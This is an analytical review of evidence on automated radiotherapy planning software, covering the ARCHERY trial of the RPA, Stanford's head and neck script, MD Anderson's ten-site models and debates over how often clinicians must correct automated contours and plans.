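The ARCHERY protocol describes a trial of the RPA at six public hospitals: two in India, two in South Africa, one in Jordan and one in Malaysia. More than 1,000 patients with cervical, prostate or head and neck cancer joined between December 2023 and December 2025. Staff approached every eligible patient in turn, so researchers could not pick scans that suited the software. The trial is also prospective, and Ajay Aggarwal, its chief investigator, told Cancerworld that a retrospective study cannot time the work properly. However, the trial excluded patients who had already had surgery to remove the tumour, and their altered anatomy is often harder to contour.

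Each patient had one planning scan and two plans. The treating clinician first drew the GTV for both plans, except in prostate cancer, where the target is the gland itself, with or without the seminal vesicles. Local staff then contoured and planned by hand, and treated the patient with that plan. Separately, the RPA drew the CTVs and organs and built a plan on its own contours. In ordinary use, a physician corrects the RPA's contours before it starts a VMAT plan, so ARCHERY was a harder test than daily practice in this respect.

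A British group that checks radiotherapy quality in clinical trials coordinated the scoring. Contours and dose each received a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | Contours | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No edits required | Meets all mandatory and optimal constraints |
| 3 | Minor edits worth considering; no major clinical effect expected | Meets all mandatory constraints but not all optimal ones |
| 2 | Major edits; could reduce the chance of cure or add side effects | Breaks the protocol in a way that could do the same |
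| 1 | As for 2, but clinical necessity made the problem unavoidable | As for 2, but clinical necessity made the problem unavoidable |

Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, scored the contours independently. If they disagreed on whether the contours passed, a third decided. A computer checked the dose against the constraints. When a plan missed a constraint, two reviewers looked for a good reason, such as a very extensive tumour, and failed the plan if they found none.

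A plan was acceptable only if contours and dose both scored 3 or 4. This rule is fairly demanding, since contours and dose must each pass more than 95% of the time for the overall pass rate to exceed 95%. But the scores still can't determine which of the two plans is better for the tonsil patient, because plan B would score 4 for dose and plan A only 3 even if the oncologist had good reason to prefer A.

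Aggarwal presented the first results in Stockholm on 18 May 2026, at the annual congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO). ESTRO's *Highlights* (2026) lists the talk as covering only cervical and prostate cancer. According to a University College London (UCL) announcement carried by ecancer, the RPA planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cases and 85% of prostate cases. It took just over an hour, compared with many hours of staff time spread over several weeks.

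The cervical result is the best evidence for this view. If about 330 cervical plans went to review and 95% passed, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 93% to 97%. The plans came from scans at hospitals on two continents, and UCL's trials unit ran the study. Laurence Court, who leads the team that built the RPA, helped write the protocol, but the study was still much more independent than most planning studies.

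The announcement uses the phrase "high standard", but the protocol also counts plans as acceptable when their contours need minor edits, so the 95% figure is a weaker claim than 95% usable as-is. The announced results do not separate the 3s from the 4s, so the share of plans that a clinic could have used unchanged is unknown. However, a 3 in ARCHERY is milder than a 3 on the MD Anderson scale, where the edits are necessary.

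The reviewers did not grade the manual plans, so the trial cannot show that the tool is "equally effective" as humans for cervical cancer, as a post from UCL's trials unit claims in OncoDaily's *Ajay Aggarwal* (2026). Aggarwal and colleagues reasonably chose to measure the RPA against international standards rather than each hospital's results. Still, it is a pity that the same reviewers did not also score the manual plans, since every patient in the trial had one. Without those scores, we don't know whether 98% of the manual plans would have passed, or 85%.

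No patient was treated with an automated plan. The investigators did not follow patients up because follow-up rates in these countries are low and because they expected no important difference in side effects or tumour control as long as a plan met the criteria. The second reason assumes that the criteria predict outcomes well enough, which a sceptic would want to see tested. The reviewers were also scoring plans nobody would use, which matters because McIntosh and colleagues found that physicians chose automated plans less often once real treatment depended on the choice.

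### The prostate result and the 90% line

Before the trial began, Aggarwal and colleagues set a target for the RPA. They expected 95% of its plans to be acceptable and wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 90%. They wrote that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate of, for example, 80%. The trial's sample size was 330 patients per cancer because, if the true rate was 95%, that number would give at least a 90% chance that the lower end of the interval would be above 90%.

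For prostate cancer, the usual approximation gives

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 330) = 0.85 ± 0.039

or about 81% to 89%. To clear 90% at the lower end, roughly 93% of the plans had to pass. The prostate plans missed by so much that even the upper end of the interval is below 90%. The formula treats all patients as independent. The planned analysis allows for differences between hospitals, and that would probably widen the interval without moving the 85%.

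The prostate result of 85% failed the test the investigators had set, and it is closer to the rate they thought clinicians would reject than to the rate they hoped for. The announcement still calls it "suitable for routine use in the clinical setting" but gives no further reason. Aggarwal adds that the tool can support prostate treatment "in any country setting".

A better argument, which the investigators did not make in the announcement, is that a physician reviews every plan, and a plan that fails goes back to the manual route the patient would have taken anyway. In a hospital short of planners, software that handles 85 patients in 100 saves a lot of time. But the people who chose the protocol's 90% line presumably knew this. The argument also relies on the physician noticing the bad plans, which at an 85% pass rate are about one in seven instead of one in twenty. ARCHERY had two or three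 experienced oncologists scoring each set of contours, and few hospitals could spare that many.

The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), changed on 17 July 2025, more than eighteen months after the first patient joined. One edit, to the primary outcome, looks like a routine update. The old wording had reviewers judge contours on "a pre-defined scale", and the new wording refers to internationally accepted guidelines. Changing a primary outcome mid-trial is usually a bad sign, because it can let investigators pick a measure that favours their results, but the new wording closely matches the protocol that Aggarwal and colleagues published in December 2023, just before recruitment began. Most of the changes to the inclusion criteria only clarify which patients could have had chemotherapy or hormone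 treatment.

A more substantial change is that the entry now excludes patients with metal implants in the treatment field, such as hip replacements, which the 2023 protocol did not do. The exclusion has good technical grounds, since metal streaks the scan and causes errors in the dose calculation. But artificial hips sit beside the prostate and are common in older men, so the 85% applies to a somewhat easier group of patients than a prostate clinic sees. The entry does not explain the change or report whether the investigators removed anyone who had already enrolled.

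King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) describes the figures as "pre-publication results". In July 2026, two months after the congress, ISRCTN still listed the study as ongoing, with no results and no paper. The head and neck results, due later in the year, matter a lot for this view because head and neck plans have several dose levels and many organs close to the target, and the best evidence on them so far comes from a single American hospital.

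### Stanford's script and its 1,000 patients

Stanford began using an automated planning script for head and neck cancer in April 2020. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong et al., 2026) covers the first three years. Unlike ARCHERY, it reports on plans used to treat patients.

The script starts only after the physician has approved all the contours, and it runs in two stages. The first stage takes under five minutes and places the beams, creates the extra outlines the optimiser needs and enters starting objectives. The planner then checks this set-up and corrects it if necessary, which avoids wasting an hour on a plan with a faulty set-up.

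In the second stage, the script makes a trial plan that aims only to cover the PTV. A neural network predicts the patient's dose from the anatomy and the dose in this trial plan, and the script turns the prediction into objectives. It then repeats the planner's loop of optimising and adjusting up to five times, stopping early if the plan meets every goal. This takes 50 to 60 minutes on an ordinary workstation, or 15 to 20 with a graphics processor.

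#### The blinded review

Before launch, the team ran the script on 10 patients the hospital had already treated. Five physicians, who did not know which plans were automated, judged whether each patient's automated and manual plans were clinically acceptable and chose the one they would use. They accepted the automated plans in 94% of ratings and the manual plans in 86%. Most physicians preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual plan for two, with one tie.

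These percentages come from 50 ratings of each kind of plan, 47 against 43. A difference of four ratings on ten patients could easily be luck. Kovalchuk and colleagues later describe the 94% as plans acceptable "as is without any edits", but they report asking the physicians only whether each plan was clinically acceptable. The review does support the more modest claim that experts liked the automated plans about as well as the hospital's own.

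Larger reviews had similar results. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite one in which 14 oncologists assessed RPA plans and clinical plans for 50 head and neck patients, and judged 88% of the automated plans and 78% of the clinical ones usable. The difference was largest in LaDose's blinded review. Reviewers in all three studies rejected some plans that hospitals had approved and used, which partly makes up for the lack of scores for manual plans in ARCHERY. Requiring 100% of automated plans to pass would therefore set a higher standard than human planners meet.

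Success can depend on where the tumour is. In another study that Kovalchuk and colleagues describe, a knowledge-based system planned treatment for 52 head and neck patients, and 86% of the plans were safe to use. Every plan for cancer of the oropharynx, larynx or hypopharynx passed. Reviewers wanted major revisions more often for tumours of the nasal sinuses, nasopharynx and skin. The tonsil is part of the oropharynx, so the tonsil patient would have been in the group where the system did best. A supporter could fairly argue that software should qualify for use one tumour site at a time.

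#### Before and after

The larger comparison covered 500 consecutive manual plans from January 2017 to March 2020 and 500 automated plans from the following three years. Target coverage reached the prescribed level, and the highest dose in the body was almost the same (107.4% of the prescription in manual plans and 107.5% in automated ones). Many organs received lower doses in the automated plans.

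| Average dose (Gy) | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem, maximum | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Spinal cord, maximum | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| Parotid on the tumour side, mean | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Parotid on the other side, mean | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Submandibular gland on the other side, mean | 38.9 | 34.7 |
| Oral cavity, mean | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Larynx, mean | 32.2 | 30.3 |
| Pharynx, mean | 37.7 | 36.7* |
| Oesophagus, mean | 15.9 | 16.7* |

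\* Not a significant difference.

A drop of about 4 Gy in the parotid on the tumour side is useful, although the average dose stays above the usual 26 Gy limit. Dose reductions for the brainstem, spinal cord, parotids and cochleae (the hearing organs) were between a fifth and just over a third smaller in the clinic than in the ten test patients. In the test, the script had also lowered the mean dose to the oesophagus by 3.9 Gy and to the pharynx by 2.0 Gy, but neither was significantly lower in the clinic. Some shrinkage is normal when a tool moves from ten chosen patients to hundreds of ordinary ones, and it is reassuring that most of the benefit remained.

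Kovalchuk and colleagues warn against reading the 1,000-patient figures as a direct comparison. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, and more of them were women. Fewer had cancer of the oropharynx (28% against 35%), and more had cancer of the mouth or the major salivary glands, though the overall mix of tumour sites did not differ significantly. If Stanford's physicians also tightened their dose goals or drew smaller targets over those six years, those changes could explain some of the drop in dose. The ten-patient test is much smaller but avoids this problem, because it compared two plans for the same patient. Doses to the brainstem, spinal cord and parotids were lower in both comparisons, so the script itself probably lowered some of them, though how much is less certain.

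It is also unclear which patients the automated group leaves out. The team assembled the group by searching the planning system for plans that the script had made. The paper does not report how many patients in those three years had plans made without the script. Its discussion mentions that the script works poorly for patients who have had radiotherapy before, so planners may well have handled the hardest cases by hand.

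The biggest difficulty for the claim that automated plans need no correction is that planners could adjust them afterwards. Dosimetrists and physicians reviewed every plan, and "minor manual adjustments might have been performed" before approval. The 500 automated plans include the adjusted ones. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe the intervention as minimal but don't report how many plans changed, how large the changes were or how long they took. The published figures are consistent with planners adjusting 5% of the plans, which would strongly support the idea that the software's own output is ready for patients, or 80%, which would suggest that a script makes a very good starting point.

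These results show that a hospital can base its head and neck planning on a script for three years without any visible loss of plan quality. That is an achievement for one of the hardest sites in radiotherapy, and a clinic deciding whether to adopt such a tool may care about little else.

### Ten cancer sites

Stanford and ARCHERY together cover three kinds of cancer, while the knowledge-based models that Chung and colleagues built at MD Anderson cover ten treatment sites. Physicians who specialised in each site scored the plans on the five-point scale before any planner had adjusted them. On average, 88% were acceptable without edits (a score of 4 or 5) and 98% were acceptable with at most minor edits (3 or above).

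| Site | Patients | Reviewers | Acceptable as is | Acceptable with minor edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 20 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Cervix | 75 | 3 | 99% | 100% |
| Prostate with lymph nodes | 20 | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Anus and rectum | 35 | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| Lung and mediastinum | 25 | 1 | 96% | 96% |
| Breast, and right chest wall | 68 | 1 | 88% | 97% |
| Head and neck | 75 | 3 | 87% | 96% |
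| Prostate | 38 | 3 | 83% | 100% |
| Liver | 20 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Oesophagus | 20 | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| Left chest wall | 25 | 1 | 68% | 88% |

The averages cover a wide range of results. Chung and colleagues wanted 90% of plans to be acceptable as is, and five of the eleven groups met that target. The left chest wall had the worst results because it lies against the heart, which made it hard to keep even low doses out of the left ventricle. About one in eight left chest wall plans was unacceptable even with minor edits.

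Some of the lower scores reflect personal preference. One of the three prostate reviewers asked for minor edits to six plans that the others accepted, because this physician wanted the line of full dose to stay within the target and the others wanted it to run slightly outside. It would be harsh to call those six plans substandard. Conversely, the reviewers accepted nearly all of the anorectal plans even though only 38% met the limits for the bladder, since the bladder lay so close to the target that no plan could have spared it fully.

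Several features of the review could have raised the scores. The physicians knew that every plan was automated and had no manual plans for comparison. Five of the eleven groups had a single reviewer. When physicians criticised something that a script could fix, the team revised the model and repeated the process. Testing the revised model on patients whose plans had guided the revisions would overstate its performance. Most of the patients and reviewers also came from MD Anderson, which had trained most of the models on its own plans. Cervical, prostate, and head and neck plans were reviewed more widely, and the cervical plans still scored 99%.

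These results make ARCHERY's prostate figure more puzzling. Chung and colleagues' reviewers passed every prostate plan at a cut-off that allows minor edits, and ARCHERY tested a system that included their models. Contouring may explain the difference. Chung and colleagues mostly planned on contours that clinicians had drawn, while ARCHERY used the RPA's own contours and failed a plan if either the contours or the dose fell short. ARCHERY's stricter dose rules may also explain it. The prostate plans in Houston met their target objectives only 46% of the time on average, yet physicians accepted them. In ARCHERY, a plan that missed a mandatory constraint failed unless two reviewers found the miss justified. If contouring is the cause, physicians could prevent many of the failures by correcting the contours before planning starts, and the prostate result would be weaker evidence against automated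 planning than it appears. The ARCHERY investigators should publish a breakdown of the failures, which would show whether contours or dose caused them.

### Forty-five studies pooled

Another abstract from the Stockholm congress, by Chou, Lin and colleagues at three Taiwanese institutions, reports a meta-analysis of 45 studies (ESTRO, *Abstract Book PART II*, 2026). The studies, published between January 2020 and September 2025, compared automated plans with expert manual plans for the same patients. Thirteen were on the head and neck, twelve on the chest, fifteen on the abdomen and pelvis, and five on other sites.

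The meta-analysis combined studies that measured different doses by using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among patients. A value of −1 means that the automated plans averaged one standard deviation lower. The pooled value was −1.06 for mean dose to the rectum (confidence interval −1.76 to −0.37) and −0.56 for the bladder (−0.85 to −0.27). Automated plans had lower average doses in every category of organ dose. On the same scale, Stanford's reduction in dose to the parotid on the tumour side is only about −0.23, because doses to that gland vary so much from patient to patient.

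The estimated difference in target coverage was −0.22, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.09. Chou and colleagues call coverage comparable because the interval includes zero, but this does not prove that there is no difference. If a minus sign means lower here, as it does for the organs, the data are compatible with automated plans covering the target noticeably less well. A planner can easily lower the dose to an organ by giving up a little target coverage, as in plan B for the tonsil patient. To rule out such a trade, a study would have to set in advance the largest loss of coverage that clinicians would tolerate, then show that the true loss is smaller.

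The studies' results also vary widely. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, account for 92% of the variation for the rectum and 83% for the bladder, which Chou and colleagues attribute to the variety of planning systems and cancer sites. A hospital therefore can't use the pooled average to predict how a particular system will perform. Teams also have little incentive to publish when their new software does worse than their own dosimetrists. Even with some allowance for this bias, it would be odd for organ doses to fall so consistently across four categories if automation had no benefit.

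Almost all the evidence for this view concerns doses and expert opinion. Kovalchuk and colleagues collected no data on side effects, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether the lower doses helped anyone. The Mayo Clinic has run a randomised trial that could help answer this, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Randomized Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning* lists it as completed. The trial compared standard planning with machine-learning-assisted planning for head and neck cancer, and measured early side effects and patients' own reports of how they felt. It used RapidPlan, the commercial software that Chung and colleagues used for their ten sites.

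## The case that automated output is a draft needing correction

Physicians accepted 88% of Chung and colleagues' plans without edits, but the team still concludes that a physician must review every plan, because even its best models failed for some patients. Many builders of these tools go further and treat the output as a first draft. *Development and Clinical Implementation of an Automated Virtual Integrative Planner* (Jaworski, Mierzwa and colleagues, 2022) describes a head and neck planning system designed to give dosimetrists a better starting point. The team's hospital uses the system routinely, and dosimetrists there still regularly change its plans.

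Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) published a debate in *Parallel/Opposed* on whether automated planning systems should minimise human intervention. Joseph Harms, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, argued that automation should raise the minimum quality of plans without limiting how good they can be. He and his opponent, Carlos Cardenas of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that clinicians must approve every plan but disagreed about how often a plan should need changing.

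### What 31 oncologists would have changed

The broadest evidence comes from the review of the RPA by Court and colleagues. Thirty-one radiation oncologists from 16 institutions in six countries scored its contours and plans on MD Anderson's five-point scale. Each treatment site had 75 test patients and at least three reviewers from different institutions. Reviewers scored only the cancers they routinely treat and judged by their own practice instead of a shared guideline.

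| RPA output | Usable as-is | Usable as-is or after minor edits |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, organ contours | 89% | 97% |
| Head and neck, lymph node targets | 40% | 93% |
| Head and neck, VMAT plans | 87% | 96% |
| Cervix, organ contours | 92% | 99% |
| Cervix, lymph node targets | 83% | 92% |
| Cervix, primary target | 33% | 75% |
| Cervix, VMAT plans | 99% | 100% |
| Cervix, four fixed beams from bony landmarks | 81% | 93% |
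| Cervix, four fixed beams from soft tissue | 79% | 96% |
| Breast after mastectomy, plans | 44% | 91% |
| Whole brain, plans | 67% | 99% |

In the cervical rows, reviewers accepted almost every VMAT plan but only a third of the primary targets, and a quarter of the primary targets needed major edits or were unusable. Even a good dose plan results in bad treatment if the target is badly drawn. The paper's abstract reports 83% and 92% for cervical targets, but those figures cover only the lymph nodes.

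The "as-is" column probably includes plans that a reviewer would have changed slightly as a matter of taste. Chung and colleagues report identical percentages for the two kinds of VMAT plan, almost certainly from the same reviews, and label them as scores of 4 or 5. If the other rows follow the same rule, the difference between the columns is the output that scored 3, which the reviewer thought needed editing.

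Court and colleagues required a score of 4 for VMAT plans but only 3 for simpler plans, because planners can easily correct them. They hoped that at least 80% of plans would pass. Of the breast plans, 91% passed, but only 44% would have passed under the VMAT rule.

#### The reviewer who passed 12%

Three of the four oncologists who scored the head and neck lymph node targets found 72% to 100% of them usable, as drawn or after minor edits, depending on the oncologist and the node group. The fourth found 12% usable. Court and colleagues suggest that this physician may be an outlier who does not accept the RPA's contouring style.

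The published average of 93% is hard to reconcile with these scores. If the four reviewers scored equal numbers of patients, the average could be at most 78%, even if the other three had passed everything. The average therefore seems to leave out the fourth reviewer's scores, and including them would lower it to about 73%.

The head and neck VMAT plans raise the same problem. One reviewer accepted 40% as-is, while the others accepted 76% to 96%. Chung and colleagues list three reviewers for these plans, but three scores can't average the reported 87% if one of them is 40%. If 87% is the average of the other three reviewers, including the fourth lowers it to about 75%. The reviewer who accepted 40% found 96% of the plans usable after minor edits, so a hospital with a similar oncologist could still use the RPA but would save less time.

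#### Beside later results

The cervical contours may have improved since 2024. More than 95% of cervical cases later passed in ARCHERY, which could not have happened if a quarter of the primary targets still needed major edits. However, the RPA was given the clinicians' GTV in ARCHERY, which may have made contouring easier, and the reviewers and scoring rules were different.

*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from English radiotherapy departments that used several commercial tools. Of 396 sets of organ contours, 15.9% needed no edits, 64.4% needed minor ones, 16.2% moderate and 3.5% major. The share needing no edits is much lower than the RPA's, but these scores cover a patient's whole set of organs, while the RPA's cover one organ at a time. If each organ had an 89% chance of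 needing no change, independently of the others, a set of 16 organs would need no edits only 15.5% of the time. The two results could therefore describe software of about the same quality.

Experts do not find every human contour acceptable either. In *Auto-segmentation of organs-of-interest clinical acceptability & reproducibility framework* (2026), they found 52% of automated head and neck organ contours acceptable, compared with 78% of the human reference contours.

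### When a correction is likely

#### Targets, especially beside the tumour

Reviewers wanted more changes to the RPA's target contours than to its organ contours, and changes to lymph node targets were most likely near the visible tumour. Court and colleagues expect some editing there, because the RPA draws the nodes without information on exactly where the tumour ends. The tonsil patient's oncologist might trim or extend the RPA's upper neck contour where it meets the hand-drawn 70 Gy target.

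The automated contours were also weaker for some organs. Only 49% of contours of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, were usable as-is, along with 56% for the heart and 71% for the larynx. Minor edits made most of the rest usable. For the submandibular glands, which make saliva under the jaw, 76% of contours were usable as-is, but minor edits raised that only to 80%, and the remaining 20% needed larger corrections.

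Some organs are hard for both people and software to contour. In the 2026 framework study, the chiasm had the lowest average score among the human reference contours, and the larynx had the lowest among the automated ones. But the limits of the scan don't fully explain the RPA's result for the chiasm, because its checking algorithm drew chiasms that reviewers accepted as-is 95% of the time.

#### Cancers that are rare in the training plans

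Jaworski and colleagues built their system from 668 head and neck plans that their hospital had used. Almost a third were for cancer of the oropharynx, but only 4.2% were for the nasal sinuses, 3.7% for the nasopharynx and 7.9% for skin. They tested the system on 52 other patients, in the study that Kovalchuk and colleagues cite. In the first round, seven plans needed changes, and five of those were for the rare sites.

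| Tumour site | Plans | Needed changes, first round | Needed changes, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oropharynx and related unknown primaries | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Larynx and hypopharynx | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth and salivary glands | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Nasal sinuses, nasopharynx and other unknown primaries | 6 | 5 in these two rows | 3 |
| Skin | 2 | (counted above) | 0 |

The rare groups are tiny, but five out of eight is a much higher rate than two out of 44. One of the failures was a plan for Merkel cell carcinoma, an uncommon skin cancer, on a patient's cheek. The plan put a hot spot of 119% outside the target.

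Between the rounds, the team revised the script to address the physicians' complaints, some of which came from preferences missing from the planning instructions. The revised script produced 48 plans that the physicians would use unchanged and none that needed major changes. This is impressive, although the second round reused the 52 patients whose plans had guided the revisions. Jaworski and colleagues still advise caution near the base of the skull.

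#### Anatomy, implants and earlier treatment

At the University Medical Center Groningen, van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, considered 99 patients with cancer of the oropharynx for automated proton planning. Planners made four of the plans entirely by hand because of difficult anatomy or objects such as dental fillings. (Another 17 patients missed out for administrative reasons or because no trained planner was available.)

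Targets on one side of the neck can also cause problems for scripts. The Michigan system at first placed the isocentre, the point around which the machine rotates, poorly for these targets. The team added a rule to detect them, but planners must still check the isocentre's position and the number of arcs. Earlier radiotherapy is another difficulty because it affects how much more radiation a patient can safely receive, and Stanford's script handles it poorly.

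#### Organs spared at the target's expense

In a test on 20 patients with endometrial cancer, AutoTPS, a planning tool described in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book, produced nine plans that were acceptable without adjustment. The other eleven needed small manual adjustments because the knowledge-based model prioritized sparing organs over covering the planning target volume (PTV).

The automated plans differed only slightly from the clinic's own. The median dose reaching 98% of the PTV was 0.43 Gy lower, and the mean doses to the bladder and rectum were each about 0.5 Gy lower. But plans are often close to a limit. Plan B for the tonsil patient met its coverage limit by only 0.1 Gy, so a loss of 0.43 Gy would have made it fail. AutoTPS also saved only seven minutes of the planner's time on average, which even a small adjustment could use up.

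A much smaller head and neck test showed the same trade-off. Green, McBeth and colleagues, in *Toward Fully Automated VMAT Planning for Oropharyngeal Cancer*, planned treatment for 12 patients with two automated methods, which a physicist and an oncologist found acceptable in 79% and 92% of ratings. The reviewers noticed that better parotid sparing sometimes came with slightly worse target coverage. Several team members work for Therapanacea, the company behind LaDose.

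#### Priorities that are not in the scan

Harms gives the example of a patient with lung cancer who also has interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs. Protecting the healthy lung may then matter more than protecting organs that normally rank above it. A planner can change the ranking in a minute if the system allows it, but a model that receives only the contours lacks the information needed to make that change.

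Jaworski and colleagues describe a patient who has lost one eye to surgery for a sinus tumour. Sparing the other eye may be worth some loss of target coverage, although coverage usually takes priority. They also report a milder example in a patient with early tonsil cancer. The planner had reduced the dose to the opposite parotid well below the objective, while the script stopped close to it. Across all 52 patients, the revised script gave that gland a median of 25 Gy, compared with 23 Gy in the plans the hospital had delivered. Both medians meet the usual 26 Gy limit, but a planner who can easily preserve more saliva will usually do so.

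Some failures fit none of these categories. One lung plan by Chung and colleagues missed half its planning goals even though the patient resembled others whose plans had turned out well. Adding similar cases to the model did not improve the plan. A clinic can send patients with sinus tumours or metal implants to a human planner from the start, but it can't identify a patient like this one in advance.

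### What the planner changes

In Michigan, minor revisions meant fitting the dose more closely to the target and making it more even. Major revisions meant removing hot spots outside the target, holding those inside it to 105–110%, or improving coverage. Most of these changes involve trade-offs.

| Problem | Usual change | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the target is too cold | Give coverage more weight, or scale up the whole plan | More dose to nearby organs |
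| Hot spot | Outline it, add an upper limit and optimise again | Cooler target round the spot |
| Dose spreads beyond the target | Add a ring round the target with its own dose limit | Less even dose inside the target |
| An organ could receive less | Lower its objective or raise its weight, often only for the part outside the target | Poorer coverage beside the organ |

Re-weighting is the least predictable of these changes. Suppose, in the region where the tonsil patient's parotid overlaps the PTV, one objective pulls the dose towards 70 Gy for the target and another pulls it towards 50 Gy for the gland. With squared penalties and weights of w_T and w_P, the lowest total penalty is at a dose of

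d = (70 × w_T + 50 × w_P) ÷ (w_T + w_P)

Equal weights give the overlap 60 Gy, as in plan B. Tripling the target's weight raises this to 65 Gy, and reaching 68 Gy takes nine times the original weight. That fixes the target, but the overlap is a fifth of the parotid, so the extra 8 Gy there adds 1.6 Gy to the gland's mean dose. The mean rises from 25.6 to 27.2 Gy, over the limit of 26 Gy, even before counting the extra dose that spills past the overlap.

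#### Why VMAT is harder to touch up

A simple plan has a few beams with fixed shapes, so a planner can usually trace a fault to one of them. If two opposed beams each give a spot 56% of the prescribed dose, the spot receives 112%. The planner can deliver a tenth of one beam's output through a small extra field that blocks the spot. This removes 5.6 percentage points, leaving about 106%, and hardly changes the rest of the plan. Court and colleagues think such fields would have raised the scores of the RPA's simpler plans, since the version they tested did not yet use them.

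A VMAT arc typically has well over a hundred control points, each with its own beam shape and output. Every part of the target receives a little dose from many of them, so no single setting causes an underdosed edge. To fix one, the planner has to change an objective and rerun the optimiser, which may also change parts of the plan that were fine. Someone must then recheck the whole plan, which explains the stricter pass mark.

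Correcting automated plans takes time. Groningen's planners spend about two hours refining each automated proton plan, compared with one to two days for a fully manual one. In *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026) estimated that a breast plan at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven would take 20 minutes of active work if nobody had to change it, and 70 to 75 minutes if a planner had to adjust the dose. The hospital's existing workflow, which already starts from automated contours and plans, takes 85 minutes.

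Researchers tested fully automated plans for 101 patients against six dose goals. For 43% of patients, the plans met every goal without changes. Another 26% needed only a corrected target and a new automated plan, while 32% needed slower, manual work on the dose. Most patients' plans therefore needed a person to correct something.

Waiting for review can also cancel out the time that automated contouring saves. In the English departments, automated contours were finished the same day, compared with a median of three days by hand, but review then took three days instead of one. The median time from scan to first treatment was no shorter, at 17 days with automated contours and 15 with manual ones. Inverarity and colleagues blame fixed review sessions that departments had booked in advance. A hospital could change its timetable, so this is a weaker objection to automation than the time planners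 spend on corrections.

### How much of the editing is style

Cardenas accepts that planners change many automated plans but doubts that the changes always help. In a breast radiotherapy study by Bakx and colleagues that both debaters cite, 74% of automated plans met all the dose goals, and small manual adjustments raised this to 86%. Planners also adjusted 35% of the plans that had already met every goal. Harms sees these adjustments as experts correcting problems that the dose goals don't capture, while Cardenas sees them as a source of variation and wasted work.

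He also cites a study in which three physicians reviewed the same plans and marked the organs they thought could receive less dose. Of the marked organs, 83% were marked by only one physician. It is difficult to call a correction necessary if two other experts see nothing wrong with the dose.

Eindhoven's results support him. Manual changes to the dose raised the share of breast plans that met all six goals from 59% to 88%, but models of tumour control and side effects showed little clinical advantage. Van Acht and colleagues note that planners adjusted plans that had missed a goal by only a few hundredths of a gray. They also trace part of the shortfall to a software update that slightly raised the dose in the automated plans. A hospital could correct that once in the settings instead of patient by patient. *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning* (2025) reports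 that the original settings produced breast plans that met fewer goals than the clinics' own, but that settings tuned on patients from four hospitals closed the gap.

Groningen's two hours of refinement mainly improved target coverage. The number of patients whose lymph node target met its coverage goal rose from 61 to 69 out of 78. The estimated risk of moderate or worse dry mouth fell only from 37.9% to 37.6%, and van Bruggen and colleagues consider such changes probably too small to matter. The side-effect models don't account for target coverage, so judging the refinement by them alone would miss its main benefit. The study did not estimate tumour control.

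The argument that edits reflect personal style is weakest for the RPA's targets, because reviewers marked many of the lymph node contours as needing a change even though the MD Anderson scale has a separate score for stylistic edits. The argument is much stronger for plans that already meet their goals, where a planner may be spending an hour on changes made out of habit.

Cardenas would have software check each finished plan and send only the outliers to a planner. This could catch AutoTPS's cold targets and the hot spot on the cheek. It would probably miss Harms's patient with scarred lungs, whose plan could meet every standard goal and still give the lungs too high a dose.

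## The case that clinics do not share one standard

Cardenas's proposed automatic check would need a standard to compare plans with, and clinics do not all use the same one. A third view of automated planning is that much of what reviewers count as failure is software following another clinic's rules. This may be why one oncologist passed only 12% of the RPA's lymph node contours. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface*, report a growing belief that no single protocol for automated planning will suit the vast majority of patients, especially across institutions.

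If one clinic's rule includes a group of lymph nodes and another's leaves it out, no contour can satisfy both, however good the software. Differences in preference matter less, because two clinics that prefer different plans may still both accept either one. The case that clinics have different standards is therefore strongest for contours, where some published rules contradict each other.

### Four ways to outline a breast

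After surgeons remove a breast tumour, many patients have radiotherapy to the rest of the breast. The American Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG) and ESTRO have published different rules for where that target ends.

| Rule | What fixes the edge of the target |
|---|---|
| RTOG 0413 | Breast tissue that a clinician can feel; drawn directly as a PTV |
| RTOG consensus | Bones and muscles |
| ESTRO, by landmarks | Blood vessels at the inner and outer edges; the lower edge stays clear of abdominal fat |
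| ESTRO, by gland | Glandular tissue visible on CT |

In *Plan quality assessment of modern radiotherapy delivery techniques in left-sided breast cancer* (2020), Ahmad, Chufal and colleagues applied the first three rules to the same ten patients. One oncologist drew all the targets and one physicist made all the plans. The maximum score for each plan was 100 points, with 40 for the dose to the target and 60 for sparing the heart, lung and opposite breast.

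| Average score | RTOG 0413 | RTOG consensus | ESTRO landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-in-field | 68 | 46 | 73 |
| Five-beam IMRT | 70 | 59 | 76 |
| VMAT | 56 | 47 | 58 |

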